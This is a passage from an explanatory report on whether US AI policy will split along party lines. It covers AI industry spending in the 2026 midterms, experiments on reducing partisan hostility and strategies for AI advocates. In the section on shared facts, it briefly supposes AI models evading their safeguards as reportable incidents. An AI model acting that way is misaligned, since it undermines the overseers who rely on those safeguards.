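Both networks cut their spending after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where spending is unlikely to change the result but may earn the winner's gratitude.

The industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other close race. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent an estimated $4.1 million to $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator, Darline Graham. Graham had argued for building more data centres, so her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, could attack both her position and her donors. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Robison's experiments suggest that such donations can weaken party loyalty.

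Other Republicans backed by AI money also lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists among them Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas who had help from the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future. The group's Kansas advertisement promoted AI and warned that Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit. Such an advertisement gives voters a party cue, because it presents AI regulation as something Democrats want.

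These losses are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for their views on AI. Democrats did well nationwide and won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many of these Republicans might have lost anyway. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found no clear sign that AI alone was deciding races. Sam Altman concluded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

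From January 2027, a Democratic Congress and a Republican president will have to agree on any national AI law, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Democrats who want stricter rules will need Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Republicans who want to block state laws will need support from Democrats, whose senators all voted against such a ban in 2025.

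## What reduces hostility between parties, and does it last?

Democrats and Republicans in Washington might find it easier to agree on AI laws if their voters disliked each other less. Many researchers and charities work on that assumption, and have tried short videos, conversations between strangers, changes to social media feeds and weekend-long organised discussions. Most of these methods reduce hostility at first, but much of the effect soon fades, and it is doubtful whether warmer feelings change how people vote or what lawmakers do.

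### Videos, articles and quizzes

The largest comparison of short treatments is the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, which Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They asked academics and campaigners for ideas, received 252, and chose 25 with help from an expert panel. They randomly assigned 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans to one of the treatments or a comparison group. Afterwards, participants rated the other party's supporters on a feeling thermometer and decided how much of 50 cents to give one of them.

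Twenty-three of the 25 treatments reduced hostility. On average, treated participants rated opponents 5 degrees more warmly than the comparison group did. They also gave opponents 19.8 cents, compared with 17.6 cents in the comparison group, so the treatments slightly changed behavior as well as survey answers.

Of the treatments tested, a brewery's advertisement reduced hostility the most, by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes the film, in which pairs of strangers build a bar together and then learn that they strongly disagree about a subject such as climate change or feminism. Given the choice to leave or discuss their disagreement over a beer, all the pairs stay. An article telling readers that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict reduced hostility almost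 as much.

Showing people how much the two parties' supporters agree on policy had a smaller effect, about 3.4 points. Democratic and Republican voters want many of the same things on AI. Publicising that agreement might help a particular bill, but it would probably do little to make them like each other.

Voelkel and colleagues also measured support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept an election defeat. Six treatments reduced this support, by 5.8 points at most, and four increased it, including the article about the exhausted majority. Only five treatments reduced support for political violence, and none by more than 2.8 points, but that support averaged just 11 out of 100 to begin with, so it had little room to fall. A video about countries where democracy had collapsed reduced support for undemocratic practices but slightly increased support for violence.

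Before seeing the results, academics and campaigners predicted that the treatments that reduced hostility most would also tend to reduce undemocratic attitudes most. They expected a correlation of about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no connection. The actual correlation was 0.25 for support for undemocratic practices and almost exactly zero for support for violence.

### How much difference do five degrees make?

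Adding 5 degrees to Americans' average rating of the other party in 2024 would raise it from 26 to 31, its 2016 level. Voelkel and colleagues similarly calculate that their average treatment reversed about eight years of growing hostility. But 31 is far below the 1978 level, and in 2016, 5 degrees would have closed only about an eighth of the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party.

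Most of the gain doesn't last. Voelkel and colleagues retested ten treatments about two weeks later, including the seven that had worked best. Six of the ten still measurably reduced hostility, but the effects had shrunk to about a third of their original size. An average rating that had risen from 26 to 31 degrees would by then have fallen below 28.

Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood found even faster decay in *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), which combined results for 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The average treatment reduced hostility by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), three-quarters of that reduction disappeared within a week and almost all of it within two weeks.

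In two experiments by Holliday and colleagues, neither combining treatments nor repeating them produced a significantly larger or longer-lasting effect. In the first, some of 3,500 people received more than one treatment in a single sitting. In the second, with more than 5,000 people, the researchers repeated a treatment later as a "booster". Hearing the message again may add little because most treatments say much the same thing, that opponents are more likeable than people think.

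*Durably Reducing Partisan Animosity* is more encouraging. Its participants received three short treatments over a week, which showed friendly contact between the parties' supporters, corrected beliefs about opponents' views and pointed out similarities. Hostility stayed lower for at least a month, and participants also felt warmer towards an opponent they knew personally. One experiment can't outweigh 25 studies, and a month is short compared with an election campaign, but the choice and timing of treatments may matter more than the booster experiment suggests.

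### Conversations between opponents

Meeting a real opponent could have a stronger effect than watching strangers on video. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls. In their first experiment, 478 people talked about a perfect day with someone from the other party, but the researchers told only about half of them their partner's party. Any difference between the two groups therefore came from knowing the partner's party.

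People who knew they were talking to an opponent came away with a much better opinion of the other party, enough to reverse about two decades of rising hostility. Three months later, the improvement had faded. In a second experiment, some pairs instead discussed what they liked about their own party or disliked about the other, which had almost no effect on hostility.

Conversations also helped in Britain. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* compared people who took part in a discussion with others on a waiting list. Those who had talked felt more sympathy for opponents, by 1.19 points on an 11-point scale, equivalent to about 12 degrees on a feeling thermometer. As in the American study, disagreement reduced the benefit. Friendly talk seems to work best when people avoid the subjects that divide them, which limits its use for settling a policy dispute.

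### Hiding hostile posts on X

Social media, unlike a single conversation, reaches people every day. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether rearranging people's feeds on X would change how they felt about opponents. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

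Participants installed a browser extension that reordered posts on X before they appeared, so the researchers didn't need X's cooperation. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for violence and opposition to working across party lines. It flagged any post with at least four of them, which was about one in ten posts in participants' ordinary feeds.

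During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 Americans completed the experiment. After three days with a normal feed, some spent a week with flagged posts pushed far down the page, while others saw more of them. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. Participants who saw fewer flagged posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees more warmly than their control group, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees more coldly. Both results are imprecise, and the true benefit of showing fewer flagged posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

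About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Piccardi and colleagues sent the final survey the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. That may matter less here than for a video, since a company could keep the new ranking permanently. But people might get used to the calmer feed, or see the same hostility elsewhere.

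Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no effect on polarisation from showing posts in chronological order or changing how much people saw from their own side. Hostile content may therefore matter more than the order of posts or the politics of the people who write them. Hiding that content didn't measurably reduce the time people spent on X or how often they reposted, but a company might care about a loss too small for this experiment to detect.

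### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think about a subject if people had the time and information to consider it properly. The organisers prepare briefing papers with arguments for and against each proposal, and a committee whose members hold different views checks that the papers are fair. The organisers then survey a random sample of the public and invite the participants to meet, usually for a weekend.

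The participants discuss the proposals in small groups, with moderators trained to hide their own opinions. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants answer the original questionnaire again in private. They never vote as a group, which reduces the pressure to agree with everyone else.

Citizens' assemblies also choose their members at random, but the members usually meet over several weekends and try to agree on recommendations. This gives a government a clearer proposal than a deliberative poll does, though researchers can better measure how each person's views changed with a poll.

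The best-known American example is "America in One Room", which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered the same survey questions without attending. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports large falls in hostility between the parties and large changes in policy views.

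Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The parties were sharply divided on 26 of these at the start, and moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26. The control group hardly changed. Agreement grew more on immigration than on some of the environmental proposals:

| Proposal | Difference between the parties' average ratings before | Difference after |
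|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Keep protection for people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent. The Dallas participants talked directly about what divided them and their hostility still fell, which did not happen in Santoro and Broockman's second experiment. This may be because people in Dallas had balanced information, a moderator and a shared task, and spent a whole weekend with the same small group. Santoro and Broockman's callers were strangers who had to explain what was good about their party or bad about the other.

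*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy et al., 2024) followed the two groups for more than a year. Ten months after the weekend, participants' policy views had moved much of the way back to where they started, and the remaining changes were no longer clear compared with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues argue that a government seeking advice can still use the judgements people reach while the arguments are fresh. But this fading is a serious problem if the aim is to make the public less divided.

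A year after the event, participants planned to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more interested in politics and more confident in their own opinions. They checked that the groups had not become less comparable as people dropped out. Still, an effect this large from one weekend needs confirmation from another experiment, especially because people who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics may differ from people who only answer surveys. The result could also make it harder to persuade both parties to support deliberation, since one of them gained so much from it.

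Bringing hundreds of people to a hotel is also expensive. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin and colleagues examine whether automated moderation could let far more people take part.

### Taiwan's search for agreement on Uber

Taiwan has used a cheaper method, an online tool called Polis. Participants write short statements and vote "agree," "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply to one another, so they can't trade insults in public. The software groups people who vote alike, then searches for statements that every group accepts.

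Suppose 180 supporters of Uber and 20 supporters of taxi drivers vote on two statements:

| Statement | Uber supporters who agree | Taxi supporters who agree | Everyone who agrees | Score across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone should be free to carry paying passengers | 90% | 5% | 81.5% | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Every driver must have insurance for passengers | 80% | 85% | 80.5% | 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 |

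An ordinary poll would put the first statement slightly ahead, but multiplying the groups' shares puts the second far ahead. A statement scores well under this method only if no group rejects it, so people who want attention for their statements have a reason to write something their opponents can accept.

In 2015 volunteers and officials in a project called vTaiwan used Polis for a consultation on Uber. Participants split into one group that favoured Uber and another that favoured taxis, but both accepted statements about insurance and fair competition. In 2016 the government drew on these statements in new rules that let licensed taxis operate through apps. The conflict with Uber continued, and the company suspended its service in early 2017 after heavy fines. It returned two months later, working with licensed rental companies.

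The consultation is good evidence that Polis can find common ground in a dispute over technology, but much weaker evidence about hostility between parties. This is because the participants were volunteers, nobody measured whether they liked each other more afterwards, and Taiwan's main parties are divided mostly over relations with China.

### Public deliberation on AI

Several governments and companies have asked members of the public to deliberate on AI. The clearest change in law came in Taiwan. In March 2024 its digital ministry convened about 450 people online to discuss how to deal with false information, including fraudulent advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements and disclose the use of deepfakes. Public anger over fraud was already strong, so the legislature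 might have acted anyway.

In Belgium, 60 randomly selected people spent three weekends in early 2024 preparing advice on AI for the government, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Negotiators had agreed on the content of the EU's AI Act the previous December, so the panel came too late to influence it.

Companies can act on the results of public consultations without waiting for a legislature, but they can also ignore them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. Participants agreed on most statements. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles, and in 2024 it added one of them, on respect for disability rights, to the principles it used for Claude. Polis can identify disagreements but not settle them, and the organisers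 left out statements that divided participants, including competing ones about whether AI should put individual liberty or the common good first.

A deliberation is more likely to change policy when someone has promised in advance to act on it. Ireland's parliament set up a citizens' assembly that recommended allowing abortion, and voters changed the constitution in a 2018 referendum. British Columbia's government promised a referendum on its assembly's proposal for a new electoral system. Nearly 58 per cent of voters supported it in 2005, short of the 60 per cent the government required. America in One Room was not tied to a decision in this way.

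### Does liking opponents change politics?

Most efforts to reduce hostility rest on the hope that people who like their opponents more will also accept compromise and punish politicians who break democratic rules. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood (2023) tested this in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability? Maybe Not*. In five experiments, they changed how participants felt about the other party's supporters, using several methods, including a game in which one of those supporters treated them well or badly. They then asked participants about politics, including how they judged their own representatives.

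The changes in feeling were as large as those that had built up over decades. Yet participants were no more willing to hold their own party's politicians to account, depart from its policy positions or support cooperation between the parties. The conversations that Santoro and Broockman studied also had little effect on such attitudes.

Voelkel and colleagues' results are somewhat more encouraging. Treatments that reduced hostility also tended to make people less opposed to cooperation between the parties and less willing to vote for candidates who had broken democratic rules. But these are survey answers, and many of the individual effects were too small to detect. A brief experiment also can't show what would happen if people liked their opponents for years and politicians adjusted.

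None of these experiments measured what lawmakers did. A Republican lawmaker who voted for the testing rule in the earlier example would still displease most Republican voters, however warmly they felt about Democrats. Reducing hostility might make those voters more forgiving, but it wouldn't change their opinion of the rule.

### Should reformers start with politicians?

Westwood argues that lasting change requires changing how politicians behave and the rewards they get for conflict, according to Dartmouth. People who feel warmer after watching a video return to the same campaign advertisements, television programmes and social media posts that made them hostile. This would explain why the effects fade so quickly. The experiment on X supports this explanation, because people's feelings changed when their surroundings did.

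Politicians can also help directly. One of the 25 treatments was a film in which the two candidates for governor of Utah in 2020 promised to accept the result of their election. It reduced support for undemocratic practices and for violence by about 2 points each. Several other treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices by more, but only one reduced support for violence by more.

The failure of short treatments for voters doesn't show that reforms aimed at politicians would succeed. Researchers can't randomly assign senators to a different electoral system, so they have to compare places that chose to change their rules, and those places may already have been less divided. Holliday and colleagues still consider genuine dialogue the most effective tool available, though it is hard to offer to millions of people. Most institutional reforms also need the votes of politicians who won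 under the existing system.

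## What could keep AI policy from following party lines, and should it?

People who work on AI policy can choose which politicians to work with, which arguments to make and what kind of rules to ask for, though they can't change how Americans elect their politicians. Much of their advice to each other draws on the history of the environmental movement. Some campaigners think avoiding party conflict is the wrong aim, because without that conflict Congress may pass only rules that the industry already accepts.

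### Allies in both parties

Heninger's main advice to activists is to build alliances in both parties at the same time. That means getting to know congressional staff and think-tank analysts on each side long before a bill needs votes. If some Republican leaders support the bill from the start, Republican voters don't get a clear cue to oppose it.

Heninger also advises activists not to give up on a party that has begun to turn against them. In 1995, after Republicans won Congress, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubts about climate change, so environmentalists might still have found allies at the others. When Al Gore made the film *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006, he could have worked with a Republican who supported climate policy, such as John McCain. Heninger warns against proposing badly designed laws, which give opponents something to rally against. Heninger also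 recommends local campaigns, because national parties often have no position on local questions.

Activists who want AI rules can find Republican allies. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes a Texas legislator and former teacher who generally favours light regulation but wants guardrails to protect children. Gage (2026) writes in *The AI Factions* that populists on the left and right together opposed the technology investors in the local votes on data centres.

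The 2026 elections were the largest test of this strategy so far. Public First, the network that wants stronger safeguards, supported candidates in both parties. Gage reports that the Democrats it supported won and most of the Republicans lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was an exception. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many of those Republicans would probably have lost whatever they thought about AI. The results left Public First with fewer Republican allies in Congress, but they don't show that the strategy was wrong.

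Support in both parties may also not be enough to pass a law, because opponents of regulation court both parties too. *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire* (Gallagher, 2026) puts the cryptocurrency and AI industries' spending on political influence at more than $520 million, much of it aimed at winning allies on both sides. If both parties are split over strict rules, AI policy won't follow party lines, but Congress may not act. In September 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described agreement on federal AI regulation that year as almost unimaginable.

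### One issue at a time

Dean Ball thinks the Biden administration turned Republicans against AI safety by attaching it to too many other causes. In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, written for Hyperdimensional after the 2024 election, he criticised an "everything is everything" approach to policy. One of his examples was a federal guide to managing AI risks that advised companies to consult environmental and advocacy groups, among others, about trade-offs involving equity and the planet. The guide was voluntary, but some state bills and laws treated it as a minimum standard.

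Ball later told 80,000 Hours that the administration had put misinformation, bias, biological weapons and the possible end of the world in one category. Opponents could then attack the part easiest to ridicule and discredit the rest. He wants people to discuss each risk separately, so that the parties can agree on biological weapons while still arguing about bias.

The Idaho bill on court software supports Ball's argument, since it passed unanimously once its sponsor dropped the requirement on bias. But nobody has measured how many Republicans turned against AI safety because of Biden's broader agenda, and many Republican legislators already preferred lighter regulation. Ball also has an interest in this debate, since he is going to build a policy team at OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

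*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from an online forum, applies similar reasoning to everything else that AI safety campaigners say in public. It gives the example of an imaginary astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, but posts about housing policy between television appearances. People would wonder how dangerous the asteroid really was. The essay says that campaigners do have to take part in politics if they want governments to license AI developers or sign treaties, but argues that they should keep quiet about immigration, feminism and the Middle East.

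A group that campaigns for AI regulation could lose supporters if it also takes positions on other issues. Suppose 60 per cent of voters support a rule that companies must test their models. If half of those voters share the group's view on abortion, and half of those who agree on abortion also share its view on immigration, only 15 per cent of all voters agree with the group on all three issues (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5). The actual loss of support would be smaller, because many people will support a group they only partly agree with.

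Some readers of the essay replied that this caution had already driven away the movement's most natural allies, people on the left, who tend to distrust powerful companies. They thought AI safety researchers who kept away from the left became too willing to work for the companies they worried about. One reader argued that AI would probably give a few people extreme power before it escaped anyone's control, so opposing concentrated power is part of AI safety rather than a separate cause. Others answered that much of the left doubts that AI works well enough to be dangerous.

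Separating the issues can also mean neglecting people whom AI is already harming, and it may be bad strategy. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 per cent of people were concerned about job losses and 27 per cent about AI that escapes control. The campaigner thinks the climate movement wasted years on scientific targets and frightening predictions before it learned to talk about effects on daily life. Another edition of Gage's *The AI Factions* describes left-wing activists who treat present harms both as real problems and as a way to recruit people for larger changes.

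Ball partly agrees, since he wants people who fear catastrophe to work on child safety. A company that wants its chatbot to respond properly to a suicidal teenager must monitor conversations, set clear limits and stop users from getting around them. It needs much the same methods to stop someone from using the chatbot to design a biological weapon. Campaigners could therefore work on both problems but propose separate bills, each with its own supporters.

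### Arguments that suit the listener's morals

Advocates can also keep their policy but argue for it from the listener's moral values instead of their own, which is called moral reframing. Feinberg and Willer (2015) tested this approach, drawing on the theory that liberals care most about fairness and preventing harm, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity.

In one experiment, people read an argument for same-sex marriage based either on equal rights or on the patriotism of same-sex couples. Conservatives were more supportive after reading about patriotism, and liberals were equally supportive either way. In another, liberals supported military spending more after reading that the armed forces help poor people escape disadvantage.

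People seldom argue like this unless told to. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, only about 9 per cent appealed to conservative values. The researchers think advocates' own moral convictions make such arguments harder to find and make advocates less willing to use them.

Moral reframing seems to work for candidates as well as policies. *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* reports that a candidate with left-wing economic policies gained support, including among moderates, by presenting them as a matter of patriotism, family and tradition. Making the policies more or less left-wing had little consistent effect. A supporter of rules that require AI testing could similarly tell religious conservatives that parents should decide which AI systems talk to their children, and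 tell liberals that untested software treats workers unfairly.

Later research gives reasons to doubt moral reframing. Wolsko and colleagues (2016) found that conservatives became more favourable to protecting nature when they read that it was patriotic and kept the country pure. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) repeated that research under a plan registered in advance and drew attention to the method's limits, as their title, *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, indicates. The theory behind the method has problems too. *The Argument and Some Objections*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, considers whether the evidence for moral differences between cultures is weak. If it is, it would be puzzling that reframing seems to work at all. Without a reliable theory, an advocate can't predict which argument will suit a new subject such as AI.

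In the experiments on same-sex marriage and military spending, the message aimed at one side did not put off the other. But each participant read only one message. In a campaign, liberals will also hear what an advocate tells conservatives. In *Threading the Needle*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht warns that obvious political opportunism can damage AI policy with both parties.

An argument can also change what people want. Someone who supports government testing because it will help the United States beat China may stop supporting it after hearing that tests slow American companies down. People who come to see a rule as a matter of loyalty or purity may refuse to bargain over details, such as how many weeks the tests should last.

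### Shared facts

Politicians might find it harder to take opposite sides if they had the same reliable information about what AI does. Some proposals for collecting this information copy aviation. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details and looks for patterns. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an accidental violation, so they have a reason to be honest. AI companies could report incidents, such as a model evading its safeguards, to a similar body. They could also all run the same safety tests and publish the results.

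An AI company that reports a near miss might reveal trade secrets or invite lawsuits, whereas airlines don't compete by hiding theirs. If the reports stay confidential, outsiders also have to trust whoever summarises them. And facts can't settle how much risk to accept. If a test showed that a model gives useful help with 1 in 20 dangerous biology tasks, both parties might accept the result and still disagree over whether the company should be allowed to release the model.

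Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members a shared source of facts on technical subjects, and put it under a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from each chamber. Some conservatives came to distrust it, partly because of its sceptical reports on President Reagan's plan for missile defence. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they stopped funding the office, both out of distrust and as part of wider spending cuts. Despite its balanced board, the office did not have enough defenders in both parties to survive.

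### Leaving decisions to experts

Lawmakers can go further and let an expert body make some of the decisions. This can calm a dispute because Congress votes once, on who decides and by what standards, which gives party leaders fewer occasions to take sides. Delegation also makes it easier for politicians to accept decisions that hurt some of their own voters.

For example, Congress used independent commissions to close American military bases. Members agreed that the country had too many bases, but each fought to save the ones at home. The commissions drew up four lists of closures from 1991 to 2005. Congress could reject a list only as a whole, and it never rejected one. But that dispute was regional, and lawmakers already shared a goal. In Britain, the licensing authority that followed the Warnock report also began work after Parliament had decided on the 14-day limit.

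An expert body can also end up serving the industry it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. AI developers would be well placed to do so because they employ many of the people who understand the most advanced models, and an agency would depend on them for information and access. The agency's staff might also hope to work for them later.

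Private auditors have a more direct conflict of interest if the companies they check also pay them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then created a board to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to clients. AI companies are now choosing their own outside auditors under the White House accord. A public body could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a fee on the whole industry, which would weaken their incentive to please any one company.

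Even an honest agency can look captured by the industry it regulates. If former employees of AI companies approve a new model, AI ethics researchers and populist Republicans are both unlikely to take their word that it is safe. Politicians can also take away experts' independence, as Robert F. Kennedy Jr. did when he dismissed every member of the vaccine committee. An expert body protects a policy from party conflict only while both parties see some advantage in leaving that body alone.

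In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht proposes protecting AI policy by drawing less attention to it. He argues that once voters care strongly about an AI issue, policy depends more on the economy and the public mood than on a rule's merits. Voters may blame AI for unemployment, for example, whatever the cause. Publicity can still help to block a bad law or win support for redistribution. But for safety rules and treaties, where a small error could make a policy useless or harmful, he wants advocates and companies to compromise early and encourage politicians to talk about something else. This resembles what *How new issues become polarized* calls subsystem shopping, except that Leicht aims to avoid attention altogether.

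Leicht acknowledges that this delays the public's say, but he argues that elected officials are entitled to work out a policy during their term, and voters can judge it at the next election. He also warns companies that if they refuse to compromise, advocates will have to turn to populists, who may demand much harsher rules. But the plan may have come too late. In an exit poll cited in *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more said the same of other issues, such as the cost of living.

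### Why some people want the parties to fight

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider would have distrusted a quiet compromise. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), he argued that the outcome of a political conflict depends on how many people join in. The stronger side in a private dispute wants to keep it private, while the weaker side gains by drawing in the public. Interest groups can't make up for the public's absence, because businesses and better-off people are far more likely to organise. If AI companies, safety researchers and congressional staff agree on a bill among themselves, there may be nobody representing call-centre workers or people living near a data centre.

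Schattschneider thought political parties were the best remedy. Most people don't have time to study legislation, but they can choose between two parties that offer different policies. Without such a choice, majority opinion may have no effect. In September 2026, Wilkins complained in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* that neither party was willing to act on widespread distrust of AI companies. A voter who wanted stricter rules could not get them by switching parties. Schattschneider would have seen voters dividing by party as partly a sign that politicians had finally given them a choice.

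The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe makes a related argument in *On the Political* (2005). People will always disagree about how to live together, she argues, and politicians who present their decisions as neutral or technical are hiding a choice between interests. If the main parties offer the same policies, angry voters turn to movements that treat opponents as enemies. Mouffe partly blames the rise of Austria's radical-right Freedom Party on decades of cooperation between the country's two largest parties. Her account fits Anelli and colleagues' explanation that the radical right gained from automation because mainstream parties had come to offer similar welfare policies.

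Mouffe distinguishes enemies, whom people want to destroy, from adversaries, who fight hard over policy but accept each other's right to take part. She thinks a healthy democracy turns enemies into adversaries, so she isn't defending hatred between parties. A Democrat and a Republican could campaign against each other over whether to pause AI development without calling each other traitors. In the United States, though, voters already dislike the other party, so a new conflict may not stay within those limits.

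Some AI campaigners make a more practical case. In *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026) writes as Zohran Mamdani's former campaign manager in the New York mayoral race and as an adviser to Guardrails Alliance, a group that opposes candidates close to the AI industry. The post argues that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of catastrophe will also reduce companies' profits, so even companies that talk about safety will resist it. It concludes that campaigners should build a movement against corporate power, as labour unions and the populist left have done before. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reported that in October the related group Guardrails Action told candidates to commit to safety regulation or face "active, mobilized opposition".

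By Gage's count, Guardrails Alliance and another populist group, Tomorrow Together, opposed 11 candidates in the general election, and all 11 lost. But most of them were Republicans, and it was a very good year for Democrats.

Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, argues that standing up to large companies on behalf of workers should come naturally to Democrats. Several possible presidential candidates seem to agree. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, cite an analysis of 21 possible candidates, which found that their posts about technology on X nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October. A group that campaigns for technology regulation commissioned the analysis, which included posts on subjects such as banning phones in schools.

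In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) thinks a Democratic campaign for regulation wouldn't turn Republicans against it, because a popular policy improves the image of the party that adopts it without losing popularity itself. garrison points out that Trump retreated on tariffs and on the federal immigration operation in Minneapolis after fierce partisan criticism. When Bernie Sanders opposed a company's surveillance cameras, many conservatives said they disliked him but agreed. garrison also wants donors to fund right-wing groups that worry about AI, since most groups will take money from people who also support the other side.

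These examples show that a president may give up an unpopular policy under pressure, but not that his supporters will keep their opinions when the other party adopts them. The history of environmental politics suggests they may not, since environmental spending was popular in both parties in 1990 and the parties still split over the issue.

### When agreement favours the industry

A law can win votes from both parties because it requires little of anyone, as with the national rule on labelling genetically modified food and the first Illinois law on AI in job interviews. The White House accord is voluntary, so companies face no legal penalty for breaking their promises. Campaigners who judge success by the number of Republican and Democratic sponsors could defend rules that change little.

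Companies also have reason to prefer a weak national law to none, if it overrides stricter state laws. themayadecline calls a bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 too timid, and takes it as evidence that the company puts its business first. But a modest bill can also reflect a judgement about what Congress will pass. California's experience shows how hard it is to tell these two motives apart. SB 53 required much less of companies than the bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed, but it became law.

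### What happens after the next election?

The main argument against party conflict over AI policy is that the other party will eventually win and can undo the policy, as Trump did with Biden's AI executive order. Campaigners who want one party's full support have to weigh a stronger rule that may not last against a weaker one that does.

Suppose a strict law passed by one party would prevent 30 per cent of serious AI accidents, but the other party repeals it after 4 years. A milder law with support from both parties would prevent 10 per cent and last for 12 years. If accidents are spread evenly over those 12 years, the two laws prevent the same number:

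*strict law: 30% × 4/12 = 10% of all accidents; milder law: 10% × 12/12 = 10%*

The strict law is better if most of the danger comes during the 4 years it is in force, as people who expect rapid AI progress may believe. The milder law is better if the danger comes later, or if any rule takes years to work because inspectors must first learn the job and companies must build their systems around the rule. People who agree about the value of bipartisanship can therefore still disagree about strategy, because they expect different things from AI.

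Some party-line laws last. A Republican Senate failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, by 51 votes to 49. Millions of people had gained health insurance and would have noticed losing it. A good AI safety law would prevent disasters, but voters wouldn't see that benefit, so fewer of them might defend the law. It might last longer if it also gave people a visible benefit, such as a right to compensation.

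International rules need more lasting support than domestic ones. Senators can ratify a treaty only by a two-thirds vote, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. A president can make weaker agreements alone, but other governments have less reason to restrict their own AI companies if the next president may withdraw. For now, ordinary bills also depend on Trump. garrison accepts that Trump is the decisive figure and hopes that pressure from people with large audiences on both sides will change his mind.

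Parties can also compete over an issue without taking opposite sides. Before the 1970 Clean Air Act, President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a Democrat who was expected to run against him, each tried to look tougher on pollution, and Congress passed a stronger law than either had first proposed. Voters still had a contest to follow, and both parties could claim credit for the law. The same could happen with AI if Republican leaders decided that stricter rules would win votes. Mills and Curi name Governor Ron DeSantis as one Republican who has moved away from Trump on AI, but Trump, the party's most powerful politician, still prefers to campaign against stricter rules.
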